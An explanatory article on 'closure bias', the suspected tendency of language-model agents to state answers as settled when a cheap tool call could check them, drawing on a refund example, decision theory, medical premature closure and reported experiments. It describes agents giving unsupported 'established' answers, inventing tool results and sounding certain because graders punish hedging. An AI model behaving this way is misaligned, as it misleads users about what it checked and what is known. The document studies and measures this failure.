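# Closure bias: why language-model agents answer when they could check

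## What closure bias means

Closure bias is a suspected tendency of language-model agents to answer an open question from what they already have when they could look the answer up. A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. An agent is a language model that can also use tools, such as a search engine or a database, and works through a task in several steps. An agent would show closure bias if it could check something, and checking was worth the trouble, but it wrote a finished-looking answer without checking.

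"Closure bias" names a hypothesis and is not an established term. Researchers have studied parts of the behaviour under other names, including "unsupported final claims" and "premature commitment", which do not all mean the same thing. A result about one of these applies to closure bias only if the definitions match, so closure bias needs a fairly exact definition.

### The agent loop

At each step, the model receives one text, its context, which holds the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents and the results of earlier tool calls. It then writes either a tool call or a message to the user. A tool call is a structured request, for example the name of a database and the number of a record. The software around the model runs the request, adds the result to the context and starts the model again. A message to the user ends the loop. It may contain an answer or a statement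 that the answer is unknown or unchecked, which researchers call abstention.

In the plain form of this loop, no separate component judges whether the evidence is sufficient. The model stops gathering evidence by writing the answer, and no later step checks whether it answered too early.

For example, a customer asks a company's support agent on a Wednesday whether her refund has gone out. The agent's context includes an email from the week before in which a staff member promised the refund for Monday. The agent can also query the ledger, the company's record of all its payments, but it replies "We paid your refund on Monday" without doing so.

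The email is good evidence that somebody made a promise, but it would read the same if the payment had failed or nobody had approved it. The reply reports the promised action as done. The agent could have distinguished these situations with one query.

### Four conditions for a closure event

A closure event is a single final answer that meets four conditions:

1. The evidence in the context leaves the answer open.
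2. The agent could make a call that would settle the question (a resolving call).
3. That call is worth its cost.
4. The agent states its answer as settled.

Condition 1 can be tested without knowing the right answer. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) gave models small tables with one missing field and allowed them one query to fill it. A separate program put each permitted value in the field and worked out the correct answer for each. If the answers differed, the question was open. The refund question is open by the same test, because the ledger entry could be "paid on Monday", "paid on Tuesday" or "not paid", and the correct reply depends on which one it is.

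Bronder's tables allow only a few values, but ordinary documents are less constrained. On a strict reading, almost nothing closes a question, since even the ledger could contain a mistake. A more workable reading treats a question as open as long as the context leaves a realistic alternative that would change the answer. People will disagree about some borderline cases, so evaluators who use everyday material have to settle them by judgement.

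Under condition 2, the query must exist, the agent must have permission to run it, and the context must describe it. The result must also settle the question, so a search that would only find a second copy of the promise does not count. Condition 3 requires that the call be worth making, so that not every shortcut counts as closure bias. This depends on the time and resources the call takes, the chance that the unchecked answer is wrong, and the damage if it is. Here the query would take perhaps a second, and without it the customer stops chasing money she never received.

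Closure bias is a systematic tendency, across many cases, to give a finished answer when a tool call that would settle the question is worth making. A single unchecked answer is not enough to show it, because a model's output is partly random and the same question can lead to a query on one run and an unchecked answer on the next. In one of Bronder's experiments, 31 question templates produced at least one unsupported claim, and 29 of them did so on only one of their two runs.

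An agent may also misjudge in both directions, skipping queries it needs and running others it does not. Such an agent is erratic rather than biased. An agent is biased if its errors lean towards stopping early and continue to do so when the wording, the tool and the stakes change. Counting closure events is not enough to establish this, because the count leaves out unnecessary queries.

### Hard cases

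If the ledger does show a payment on Monday, the reply was right but still a closure event, because none of the four conditions depends on whether the answer is true. Bronder built this possibility into the tasks. Each visible table has two hidden versions of the missing value, one that makes the model's answer correct and one that makes it wrong, and the model sees the same table either way. In 64 cases that called for a check, the model gave 21 unsupported answers, 11 of which happened to be right. A grader who looked only at correctness would have passed those 11, more than half of the unsupported answers.

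Doctors have had the same problem. In *Premature closure?*, a commentary on diagnostic reasoning, Dhaliwal (2017) blames hindsight for how colleagues judge quick decisions. When a physician makes a challenging diagnosis from a few pieces of information, people call her brilliant if she is right and call it premature closure if she is wrong. An agent that is nearly always right on the strength of such emails arguably isn't guessing. This point belongs under condition 3, because a good record over many cases, unlike a single lucky hit, lowers the value of checking.

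Suppose the agent instead writes that the refund "probably" went out on Monday. Condition 4 fails, so this is not a closure event. It is still a tool skip, the wider term for any case in which an agent does not make a call it needs. *AgentHabit* (2026), a scheme for classifying how agents behave on everyday tasks, makes a similar distinction. Under its rubric, the grader looks for the first missing fact that could change the result, then separates agents that proceed with flagged assumptions from agents that proceed with unflagged ones and treat "unsupported information as established".

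Adding "probably" to an answer does not always show the customer what the agent has left unchecked. If the agent adds it to every answer, she learns nothing from it about her refund. A reply such as "the email promised Monday, and I have not checked the ledger" is better because she learns which check is missing and can ask for it.

An agent may also check a little and then stop. For example, a user wants to know the notice period in a forty-page contract. The agent opens the file, reads on page 1 that the period is thirty days, and answers, but an amendment on page 31 makes it sixty. Counting tool calls would not reveal the problem, since the agent did make one. But the conditions apply at the moment of answering, when the agent could see from its context that it had not read the other 39 pages of a kind of document that often has amendments. The resolving call is then either a series of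 calls or one search of the file for the word "notice", and condition 3 has to use the effort of whichever takes less.

Existing audits may classify such a case differently. *SearchAuditor* (2026), a scheme for tracing search agents' failures to their causes, has separate categories for a "Search Coverage Gap", in which the model did not inspect a key evidence path, and an "Unsupported Answer". The auditor must choose a single primary cause, the earliest and most explanatory one. The contract case could fit both categories but would probably be classified as a Search Coverage Gap, so a reader who looked for closure events only among the unsupported answers would miss cases like it.

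The most awkward case is an agent that does not notice the gap. It may read "we will refund you on Monday" as a report that the refund was paid, with no sign in its reasoning text that anything is missing. The four conditions still hold, because they concern the evidence and the answer, not anything inside the model. But the case is weak evidence of bias, because a simple misreading would produce the same reply.

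Bronder also quotes a different kind of trace, in which the model first wrote that the missing field could change whether a second candidate qualified. It then wrote that the candidate should not count because nothing confirmed the field as a yes, although the instructions had said that a missing value means unknown, not false. The model had stated the gap in its own reasoning and still treated the question as settled. Bronder does not take this one archived example as proof of a hidden mechanism or a general tendency, but it shows that failure to notice the gap cannot be the whole explanation.

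### Neighbouring failures

Several other failures leave the customer with the same wrong belief about her refund. They differ in what the agent did before it replied.

| What the agent does | What the failure is |
|---|---|
| It runs no query and replies that the company paid on Monday. | Closure event |
| It runs the query, the ledger shows no payment, and it still replies that the company paid on Monday. | Ignored tool result |
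| It runs no query and replies that the ledger confirms a payment on Monday. | Invented tool result |
| It has no access to the ledger and replies, wrongly, that the company paid on Monday. | Ordinary factual error, with no tool at hand |

If the agent ignored a result it already had, condition 1 fails because the evidence that would settle the question is already in the context. More checking would not help that agent, and how often agents ignore results is a separate measurement. If the agent had no ledger to query, condition 2 fails, and it should have abstained.

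Invented results are harder to separate from simple closure events because they can meet all four conditions, but they also give a false account of what the agent did. A model may even write text in the format of a tool result, and a grader who reads the transcript without the tool's log will then think the answer is supported. An evaluation should count these cases separately, since they mislead the user about the check as well as the refund.

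"Closure" also has a meaning in logic and database theory. Under the closed-world assumption, a reasoner treats a source as complete and takes whatever it does not list to be false. If the ledger records every payment, an empty search result means that no payment went out. In Bronder's trace, the model made this assumption about a table whose instructions ruled it out. Wrongly assuming that a source is complete can lead to a closure event, but it is a specific error of inference, whereas closure bias is a claim about when agents stop.

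### The human ideas behind the name

The word "closure" comes from research on people. *Motivated closing of the mind* (Kruglanski and Webster, 1996) sets out a theory of the need for cognitive closure, a desire for definite knowledge on some issue. A person in this state cares more about having an answer than about which answer it is. The encyclopedia entry *Need for Closure* (Brizi, 2020) quotes Kruglanski's later definition of the need as a desire for "a firm answer to a question, any firm answer". Some people have a stronger need than others, and a situation can also arouse it.

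Kruglanski and Webster attribute the effects of the need for closure to two tendencies. Urgency is the tendency to reach closure as soon as possible by "seizing" on early evidence, and permanence is the tendency to keep it as long as possible by "freezing" on the judgement. In a chapter of the same title, they add that seizing and freezing imply, at the least, that people process less information when the need is high. Closure bias covers only urgency. The equivalent of freezing would be an agent that has read the ledger but still relies on the email, which is a case of ignoring a tool result.

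Medicine is a closer parallel, because a doctor can usually order another test. Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, examined 100 cases of diagnostic error. The most common cause was premature closure, meaning that the doctor stopped considering reasonable alternatives after reaching a first diagnosis. Inadequate knowledge was an uncommon cause. However, the study included only known errors, so it left out quick diagnoses that turned out well. *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis* describes premature closure in terms that apply almost unchanged to an agent: the clinician decides before gathering enough information to rule out other causes, although choosing what information to collect is part of the reasoning.

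*From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong* (Newman-Toker, 2013) describes such a case. Doctors gave a 44-year-old man with masses in his brain a provisional diagnosis of vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. Over the following months, the word "provisional" disappeared from his chart and the clinicians stopped thinking of the diagnosis that way, while repeat scans showed the lesions growing. Four months after he first came to hospital, a second biopsy found an aggressive brain tumour. Newman-Toker also criticises the team for an early CT scan, which was needless because the man would have needed an MRI whatever it showed. Condition 3 similarly accounts for calls that are not worth making.

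Researchers disagree about whether premature closure is itself a bias. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) had 58 medical students diagnose 12 written cases, some of which contained a striking but misleading detail. When the detail came at the start, mean accuracy fell from 0.27 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, and reading time fell from 0.49 to 0.44 seconds per word. When it came at the end, accuracy fell to 0.17, but reading time did not change significantly. The researchers conclude that the misleading detail causes the errors, and that students stop early because it makes them confident. They concede that students could also have read faster because they were looking for confirmation, and that the instruction to work quickly may have enlarged the effect.

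The same doubt applies to agents. The support agent may have no bias towards finishing and may simply give a promise too much weight as evidence of payment. It would then stop early because it judged the question settled. That would be better called overconfidence, and the fix would be to change how the model weighs evidence. The four conditions identify the event under either explanation, so further experiments are needed to tell which is right.

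The analogy also does not justify attributing a felt need to a model. The psychological theory concerns motivation. Brizi's entry describes unpleasant feelings when a person cannot get closure and pleasant ones when closure arrives, and the scale that Webster and Kruglanski (1994) devised in *Individual differences in need for cognitive closure* covers discomfort with ambiguity among other traits. A closure event consists of a context, a call the agent did not make and a sentence it wrote, none of which is evidence of discomfort. Training that rewards complete-looking answers could produce the same record without any feeling. Findings about people, such as the effect of an early misleading detail, are therefore hypotheses to test on agents.

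## How it differs from a speed-accuracy trade-off

Every tool call takes time and some cost money, so a good agent will answer some questions without checking. Closure bias is a claim about the other cases, where skipping the check loses more than it saves. To tell the two apart, we first need to define when skipping a check is sensible.

### Evidence and thresholds

People who decide faster tend to make more mistakes, and so do monkeys, bumblebees and house-hunting ants. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, dates the first demonstration of this trade-off in choices to 1911, when Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer and found that their accuracy varied with the time they took.

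The usual explanation of the speed-accuracy trade-off is sequential sampling. The decision maker collects evidence piece by piece and stops when the evidence for one option reaches a threshold. Wald (1945) developed the statistical version in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. Suppose an inspector has to decide whether a batch contains too many defects. She tests one item at a time, updates the odds that it does, and stops once the odds pass a limit that depends on the error rate she will accept. Each test takes time and effort, so she tests no more items than she needs.

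Heitz describes a 1958 experiment by Becker in which people looked at cards marked P or Q and had to say, for example, whether the cards came from a source with twice as many Ps as Qs or from one with equal numbers. If both sources are equally likely at the start, each P multiplies the odds of the "twice as many" source by 4/3, because a P has a chance of 2/3 in that source and 1/2 in the other. Each Q multiplies the odds by 2/3. Someone who settles for odds of 3 to 1 can stop after four Ps in a row, with up to a one in four chance of being wrong. Someone who wants odds of 9 to 1 needs eight Ps in a row, which reduces the chance of error to at most one in ten. Becker's participants behaved roughly as Wald's mathematics predicts.

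Animals and people can change their threshold, the amount of evidence they need before they choose. *Brain and Behavior in Decision-Making* (Cassey, Heathcote and Brown, 2014) reanalysed an experiment that used a coloured cue to tell two monkeys before each choice whether to be fast or accurate, and enforced the cue with rewards and time-outs. The monkeys slowed down when the cue called for accuracy, although the researchers estimated from their model that the monkeys ignored that cue about 10% of the time. Researchers dispute whether only the threshold changes. In this model, the monkeys also took in evidence faster when the cue called for speed. *Tuning the speed-accuracy trade-off to maximize reward rate in multisensory decision-making* (Drugowitsch, DeAngelis and colleagues, 2015) found that people also adjust well, trading speed against accuracy in a way that earned them close to the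 highest possible rate of reward.

In a speed-accuracy trade-off, the decision maker gives up accuracy for speed at some rate, and that rate changes when delays or errors matter more, so a habit of being quick is not enough to count as one.

### When a check is worth making

The support agent from the refund example has a simpler decision than Becker's participants. It doesn't have to choose how many small pieces of evidence to collect, because one ledger query will settle the question. Four numbers decide whether the query is worth making:

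- p is the chance that the agent's answer is right without the call.
- q is the chance that it is right after the call.
- L is the loss if the answer is wrong.
- c is the cost of the call, including the time it takes, in the same units as L.

If the agent answers at once, its expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it makes the call first, its expected loss is (1 − q)L + c. The call is worth making when the second amount is smaller, which simplifies to:

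(q − p)L > c

Suppose that 80% of refunds promised in such emails go out on the promised day, so p = 0.80, and that the ledger is nearly always correct, so q = 0.99. Suppose also that a wrong answer carries a loss of 100 and the query a loss of 1. Answering at once has an expected loss of 20. Checking first has an expected loss of 2, with 1 from the remaining errors and 1 from the query. The query reduces the expected loss from errors by 19 and adds only 1, so skipping it saves nothing overall. Skipping would make sense only if the query added a loss of 19 or more.

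Models of human choice use the same kind of sum. In *Optimal policy for value-based decision-making*, for example, the decision maker tries to maximise the expected value of the reward minus a penalty c for each second spent gathering evidence.

Under the same rule, the agent should sometimes skip the query. If the company sends such emails only after its bank has accepted the payment, p might be 0.985. The query then saves 0.5 and costs 1, so the agent should answer from the email. It should also skip the query if a mistake would cost only 3, or if an accountant had to find the record by hand at a cost of 25. None of these skips is a closure event, because the query would cost more than it saves.

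A call can make the answer worse, in which case the agent should skip it even if it takes no time. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-120B about "Sky Blue". Without a search, the model described the colour, and every claim in its answer passed a fact check. A web search returned mostly pages about Coventry City, a football club nicknamed the Sky Blues. The model then wrote about football, and its score for factual accuracy fell from 1 to 0.58.

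### Why one skip proves little

The rule uses the true values of p, q, L and c, but an agent can act only on its own estimates. Call these p′, q′, L′ and c′. An agent might also lean towards finishing for reasons that none of the estimates captures. A residual term, b, can stand for this reluctance to check. The agent then makes the call when:

(q′ − p′)L′ > c′ + b

This model is an illustration and not a published result. The word "reluctance" describes only the agent's choices.

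In the refund example, any one of four errors is enough to make the agent skip the query, even if everything else is right.

| What goes wrong | True value | The agent skips the query if |
|---|---|---|
| It overestimates its unaided answer | p = 0.80 | p′ is 0.98 or more |
| It overestimates the cost of the call | c = 1 | c′ is 19 or more |
| It underestimates the damage from an error | L = 100 | L′ is about 5 or less |
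| It is reluctant to check | b = 0 for an unbiased agent | b is 18 or more |

The agent would also skip the query if it underestimated the tool and put q′ at 0.81 or less. Smaller errors can also add up. With p′ at 0.90, L′ at 50 and c′ at 2, the agent expects the query to save 4.5, so a b of only 2.5 is enough to make it skip.

The customer gets the same reply in all these cases. An observer who sees one skipped check learns only that the left side of the inequality was no larger than the right. A hundred skips under the same conditions would show that the behaviour is regular, but not what causes it. Heitz makes a similar point about people, whose average speed and accuracy in a single condition depend on both their strategy and the difficulty of the task. Researchers therefore vary the deadline or the payoffs and measure how speed and accuracy change.

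### Where the predictions differ

The most useful change is to make the call free and tell the agent so. If c′ is zero, any improvement justifies the call, however small the stakes. An agent that had skipped the call only because it underestimated the damage or overestimated c′ would now check. If the agent still skips calls that would improve its answers, either it believes the tool adds nothing or b is positive.

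Raising the stakes can help to separate overconfidence from a fixed reluctance to query. Suppose the call is free and b is fixed at 30. The agent skips the query when the penalty for an error is 100, because querying reduces the expected penalty by only 19, but it makes the query once the penalty exceeds about 158. An agent that puts p′ as high as q′ expects no benefit at any stakes and never makes the query. So if an agent doesn't respond to stakes at all, this suggests overconfidence more than a fixed reluctance. It could also mean that the agent ignores what it is told about stakes, or that b grows with them.

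Unlike a speed-accuracy trade-off, closure bias also predicts that the agent will skip the check more often when its draft answer looks more finished, even if p, q, L and c stay the same. For example, the agent's context might contain either a rough note, "refund Monday, per email", or a polished reply that is ready to send. Both give the email as their only source. The polished reply adds no evidence, so an agent that only trades speed against accuracy should query the ledger equally often in both cases.

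| Change | Prediction of a sensible trade-off | Prediction of closure bias |
|---|---|---|
| The call becomes nearly free | The agent makes every call that it expects to improve the answer noticeably | The agent still skips some of these calls |
| The deadline is longer | The agent checks more, because time costs less | The agent still skips some calls when it has plenty of time |
| Errors become more expensive | The agent starts to check once (q − p)L exceeds c | The agent starts to check later than this, or not at all |
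| The draft looks more finished but contains no new evidence | No change | The agent skips more often |

The last row is the most distinctive, but it needs careful interpretation because a polished draft might make the agent more confident, which would raise p′ instead of b. Asking the agent how sure it is before it decides would help only if its stated confidence were reliable. An evaluation therefore has to vary these conditions separately and also measure confidence.

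### What models do when they can choose

Wu and colleagues come close to measuring the quantities in the checking rule. They ran each model on the same questions without the tool, with a required tool call, and with a free choice of whether to call it.

In this framework, a model has a "true need" for the tool on a question if its score without the tool falls below an acceptable level. The "true utility" of the tool is the score with it minus the score without it. When answers are simply right or wrong, the average utility over many questions estimates q − p. Utility can be negative, as in the Sky Blue case, but can never exceed the room for improvement, 1 − p. If a model has good evidence that its unaided answer is almost certainly right, it can therefore skip the call without any information about the tool. The third part, affordability, is whether the gain is large enough to justify the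 call or, when calls are limited, whether the model uses them where they help most.

The researchers tested GPT-5.5 from OpenAI and six open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. Three tasks used web search: 500 requests to describe something mentioned in real chat logs, 500 questions from real users, and 314 short factual questions. The other three used a free calculator, on 1,319 word problems with large numbers, 1,000 chains of multiplications and 1,000 squares of numbers with up to 40 digits. All scores run from 0 to 1, and these five results show how much the models and tasks differ:

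| Model and task | No tool | Always tool | Free choice | Best choices in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, descriptions | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5, descriptions | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5, short factual questions | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Mistral Small 3.1, large squares | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B), multiplication chains | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 |

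The last column is an unfair standard for a real agent because it reports the better of two answers, chosen after both were scored. Even an agent with perfect estimates of p and q would usually fall short of it, so the gap between free choice and hindsight doesn't measure bias.

GPT-OSS-120B needed help with 350 of the 500 descriptions, and a compulsory search improved its answers on 154 of those. It did well on the other 150 without help, but the search made its answers worse on 48 of them. When the researchers repeated the task with the Perplexity search engine and let the model choose whether to search, it skipped 94 of the 173 searches that would have improved its answer. It also searched on 65 of the 327 descriptions where searching did not help. The model therefore skipped useful searches at a much higher rate than it ran unhelpful ones.

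That looks like a tendency to stop early, but the instructions may have caused some of it. The models were told to use tools only when they "genuinely need external information", and to decline the tool if they already knew the answer. A model that followed these instructions but overestimated its knowledge would produce the same record even if b were zero.

The calculator results come closer to the condition in which checking is free. Mistral Small 3.1 got essentially none of the 1,000 large squares right on its own. The calculator would have corrected 656 of them, but the model skipped it on 305 of those. Saving time cannot justify this, however much time is worth, because the unaided answers were almost worthless and the tool was local and free. But the model also called the calculator on 204 questions where it did not help, so it was not simply avoiding the tool. Most of the other models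 used it on nearly every large square. Llama 3.2 used it on all 1,000 and got none right, because it failed to use the tool or its output properly.

Wu and colleagues report that GPT-5.5, the most capable model in the study, also made both kinds of mistake on the description task, sometimes searching when it didn't need to and sometimes not searching when it did. On the multiplication chains, it called the calculator 66% of the time, although it was right 99% of the time without the calculator. These unnecessary calls are hard to reconcile with a general reluctance to use tools.

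The researchers also tested whether models search less when searches have a higher price. They gave the models a total budget of $10,000 for the 500 descriptions, varied the stated price of a search, and updated the count of searches used so far. When the prompt also stated how many searches were left, most models searched less as the price rose, but they regularly went over budget. Llama and Mistral hardly responded to the price. When the models had to work out how many searches were left, none of them kept their use under control. These results are poor evidence for a well-tuned trade-off, but they aren't evidence of closure bias either, because the models spent too much on searches.

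The study cannot isolate b, partly because of how it defines "perceived utility". Wu and colleagues treat a tool call as a sign that the model expects the tool to be useful, so a skipped call counts as a belief that the tool would not help. But a reluctant agent could skip a tool even if it expects the tool to help. The researchers separately asked the models whether they needed help, but the answers changed with the wording of the question and did not reliably predict the calls.

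Wu and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the open models' internal activity. These generally predicted true need better than the models' own statements did, but they were worse at predicting whether the tool would help. For GPT-OSS-120B on the descriptions, the classifiers scored 0.78 for need and 0.69 for utility, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that a model may estimate q less well than p.

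The search results have another weakness. A separate language model graded the descriptions and the user questions, and the researchers consider their check of its grades against human judgement limited. The calculator scores don't have this problem because each question has one exact answer.

### The argument from abstention

So far the argument has been about the missing call. But a closure event also includes a claim: the agent states its answer as settled. This part is harder to explain by haste, for the following reasons:

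1. An agent in a hurry gains time by skipping the query.
2. "The email promised Monday, and I have not checked the ledger" requires no query, and takes about as long to write as "We paid your refund on Monday".
3. The two replies therefore save about the same amount of time.
4. A preference for saving time gives the agent no reason to choose one over the other.

It follows that haste alone can explain why the agent didn't check, but not why it wrote as if it had settled the matter.

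The argument does not rule out overconfidence, because an agent that is 98% confident in its unaided answer may see nothing worth flagging. The second premise also covers only the current reply. An honest answer may lead the customer to ask for the check, which the agent then has to do anyway. An agent trying to keep the whole conversation short could therefore have a reason to sound certain.

A stronger reply is that the people who grade or use these systems punish hedging. In the study by Wu and colleagues, for example, the grader had to give 0 to any "speculative" or "hedged" answer to a short factual question, the same as a wrong answer. On the open-ended questions, a refusal that made no checkable claim also scored 0 for factual accuracy.

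Under such a scheme, the confident claim is a reasonable choice. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, then with p = 0.80 an unsupported claim earns 0.80 points on average, while admitting that it has not checked earns the agent none. Making the call earns 0.99 points, minus a deduction for the time the call takes. The unsupported claim is therefore the best option only if that deduction exceeds 0.19 points. Haste and grading together can explain both the skipped call and the certainty when the deduction is that large, but not when it is close to zero, because the same grading then rewards checking.

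Real users are different because they also suffer from the errors. If a wrong answer about the refund causes a loss of 100, an unchecked claim has an expected loss of 20. Sounding certain is better than admitting the gap only if the admission causes a loss of more than 20 in annoyance and extra work. That could be true for a customer who wants a quick answer to a trivial question, but it is unlikely for someone who will stop chasing missing money because of the answer.

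### Is it only a wrongly learned price?

A defender of the trade-off account can still argue that the agent is making an ordinary trade-off with an outdated value of c. Perhaps calls were slow or expensive during training, and the agent still behaves as if they are.

In *Emergent mechanisms of evidence integration in recurrent neural networks*, researchers trained a small neural network to make decisions about noisy images, with a penalty of 0, 0.005 or 0.01 for each extra observation. The network learned to stop sooner when the penalty was higher, and it lost some accuracy on the noisiest images. A network trained with the highest penalty would stop too early if the penalty were removed and its behavior didn't change, but the experiment didn't test this.

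Research on people can be reinterpreted in the same way. *Of monkeys and men* discusses studies in which some participants collected more evidence than they needed to earn the most reward per unit of time. One suggested explanation is that they valued accuracy for its own sake, but almost any behaviour can look optimal if researchers have enough freedom in what they assume people value.

The objection is partly right. In the inequality above, c′ and b appear only as a sum, so an agent with c′ = 20 and b = 0 makes the same choices as one with c′ = 1 and b = 19. If b were constant, a record of calls and skips at one true price would not be enough to distinguish it from a wrongly learned price. The difference also wouldn't matter to the customer, who would get the same unchecked answer either way.

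But this objection can be tested, because the price applies to every call, useful or not. An agent that overestimates the price should make few unnecessary calls. Mistral Small 3.1 skipped hundreds of useful calculations but also made hundreds of useless calls, so overestimating the price cannot fully explain its behavior. A wrong estimate should also matter less once the agent learns the correct price. That test works only on agents that respond to stated prices, and several of the models Wu and colleagues tested barely did.

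Varying how finished the draft looks is a better test. A query takes the same time and compute whether the context contains a rough note or a polished reply. If the agent skips the query more often with the polished reply, a defender of the trade-off account has to say that the learned penalty for querying rises as the draft looks more finished, which is the same claim as closure bias. The remedies would also differ. If the penalty is wrong in every context, the agent needs training with realistic penalties. Making the agent decide whether to query before it writes any of the answer might reduce the skipping if the draft is the cause.

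## Experiments in which one call would settle the question

Researchers can rarely be sure what a model already knows when they test it with ordinary questions, so Bronder used tasks whose answers depended on one made-up value. No model could have learned this value in training, and a single query would return it.

### A table with one missing value

Each task consists of a table of five candidates and a rule for picking one. The table has the entry NOT_SUPPLIED in place of one important value. The model must either name the only candidate who meets the rule and mark the answer "established", or name nobody and mark it "not established".

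In one archived task, a candidate needed YES in three fields. Lucas had all three. Emma had YES in two, but the entry for whether her checksum matched was missing. Nobody else could qualify, so the correct answer depended on Emma's missing value:

| Emma's missing value | Who qualifies | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| YES | Lucas and Emma | Not established |
| NO | Lucas only | Lucas, established |

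Half of the tasks in the main experiment follow this pattern. In the other half, the second revision of a record determines each candidate's current state, and one candidate's entry for that revision is missing.

Bronder's instructions removed most reasons not to check. He told the model that a missing value meant unknown rather than false, that it must not assume anything unstated, and that there might be no single answer. The prompt also gave the exact location of the missing value and allowed one query to read it.

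An unchecked "Lucas" is right about half the time if the table's two hidden versions are equally likely, while an answer given after the query should almost always be right. By the checking rule, (q − p)L > c, with p at 0.5 and q close to 1, the query is worth making unless its burden, c, is more than about half the loss from a wrong answer. Bronder attached no penalty to the query, and the model had no other use for its one attempt, so the query was worth making on almost any estimate of c.

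### Detecting an unsupported claim

The program that tests whether a question is open, which Bronder calls the controller, also detects unsupported claims. It tries each permitted value in the missing field, then examines the model's first final answer. If the correct answer depends on the missing value but the model still gave a name and marked it "established", the controller counts the claim as unsupported.

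For Lucas and Emma, YES leads to "not established" and NO leads to Lucas, so "Lucas, established" is unsupported whatever Emma's real value is. The controller doesn't need an answer key because it never reads the hidden value. It also doesn't need the model's stated confidence or reasoning.

For the same reason, the controller catches lucky guesses, such as "Lucas" when Emma's hidden value is NO. Lucky answers also occur in less artificial tasks. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), agents ran simulations to answer questions with numeric options. Depending on the agent, 5% to 31% of correct numeric answers came from runs in which the agent never saw the right value. In most of those runs, it had picked the nearest option.

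The method works only if someone writes the task's rules as a program that can work out the answer for every possible value, which is easy for a small table but hard for a folder of emails. The controller also checks only for claims that are too strong, so a model that answered "not established" to everything without making any queries would get a perfect score.

### How often the models overclaimed

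In his main experiment, Bronder ran Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on 256 tables. He ran each table twice with different random seeds, which fix the model's random choices as it writes. He then tested Google's Gemma 4 31B on tasks of the same design.

| First response | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Called the tool | 469 | 512 |
| Answered without calling | 39 | 0 |
| Reached the length limit | 4 | 0 |
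| Total | 512 | 512 |
| Unsupported claims | 33 | 0 |

Qwen called the tool in 92% of its responses and made an unsupported claim in 6.4%. Bronder's statistical bounds on the underlying rate of unsupported claims are about 4.8% and 8.5%.

Qwen answered without a call 39 times, and 33 of those answers (85%) were unsupported claims. It rarely wrote that the question was open, although doing so would have required no query and hardly any extra text.

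Gemma may have called the tool every time because a value was missing, or because it calls any tool it has. Bronder did not test it on complete tables, which would have separated the two explanations. He also ran Gemma with the sampling settings recommended for Qwen, which make the output less random than Google's own settings for Gemma do. The two models used different prompt formats and were compressed versions of different networks, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

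Qwen's rate also varied between experiments. In two smaller studies, Bronder found 4 unsupported claims in 64 responses and 14 in 256, both close to 6%. But in the experiment he used to test an automatic check, the model made 21 such claims in 64 cases, or 33%. The rate evidently depends a great deal on details of the setup, and none of these figures is an estimate for real use.

The models at least stayed the same throughout, because Bronder ran fixed copies on his own workstation. Shortly before, in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), he had used an online service to test how often Claude Opus 5 adopted an unsupported code that appeared in a tool result. It did so in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 four days later. The model may have changed in between, but with samples this small, chance could also explain the drop.

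### Replaying the same moment with different evidence

A model run of this kind keeps no memory apart from the text it receives. Bronder could therefore return to the moment just after an unsupported claim by rebuilding that text exactly. He then added a tool result and let the model continue. He did this three times for each of the 33 claims, with the same random seed and a different result each time:

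| Tool result | What it reveals in the Lucas example | The model's next answer |
|---|---|---|
| Disqualifying | Emma's value is YES | Withdrew the claim in 33 of 33 cases |
| Supporting | Emma's value is NO | Kept the claim in 33 of 33 cases |
| Uninformative | The query reached the field but returned no value | Kept the claim in 33 of 33 cases |

Within each set, the tool results differed only in one character, a code letter whose meaning the prompt had explained. In an earlier version, the same letter was always disqualifying, so the model might have learned to retract its claim whenever it saw that letter. Bronder therefore rotated the meanings of A, B and C between tables in the main experiment. The model retracted its claim in 14 of 14 cases when A was disqualifying, 10 of 10 when B was, and 9 of 9 when C was.

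Everything else stayed the same, so the information in the tool result must have caused the withdrawals. An extra turn, a reply from the tool and a chance to think again had no visible effect by themselves. But with only 33 cases, the true rate of withdrawal after an uninformative result could be as high as 8.7%.

In these replays, Qwen used the evidence correctly once it had it, which suggests that its weak point was getting the evidence. But the replays cover only one kind of correction, and Bronder did not test whether a model that had wrongly answered "not established" would name a candidate once the evidence supported one.

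After the uninformative result, the model repeated "Lucas" every time, although the result added nothing about Emma and the correct response was "not established". This is also a difficulty for closure bias, because the model had already used its one query, so a reluctance to call the tool cannot explain the second answer.

The model may have been holding on to its earlier claim, which would resemble "freezing" in people. Or it may have repeated the mistake in its reasoning about Emma, where it argued that she should not count because nothing confirmed her missing value. If that mistake also produced the first answer, the model stopped early because it wrongly thought the table was enough, not because it preferred to finish.

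A more obvious failure message might have worked better, since Bronder's uninformative result differed from a successful one only in its code letter. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) forced models to call tools that returned no usable data and examined their answers. Almost all the variation in the results depended on whether the tool openly reported the failure, for example with a timeout message, or returned something empty with a status that looked like success.

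### An automatic check

Bronder also used the controller to correct the model as it worked. Whenever the model made an unsupported claim, the controller ran the authorised query, added the result to the context and prompted the model for a new answer. It did not predict whether the claim was wrong.

He tested this on 64 cases in which a value was missing. Qwen obtained the evidence by itself in 41 of them and answered "not established" in 2. It made unsupported claims in the other 21, so the controller added 21 queries. Qwen then corrected the 10 wrong claims and kept the 11 that had been right by luck, now with evidence. The number of correct answers rose from 54 to all 64.

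The controller added about two queries for each error it removed. The queries that corrected nothing still turned a guess into a supported answer. Intervening only on wrong answers would have required knowing the correct answers in advance.

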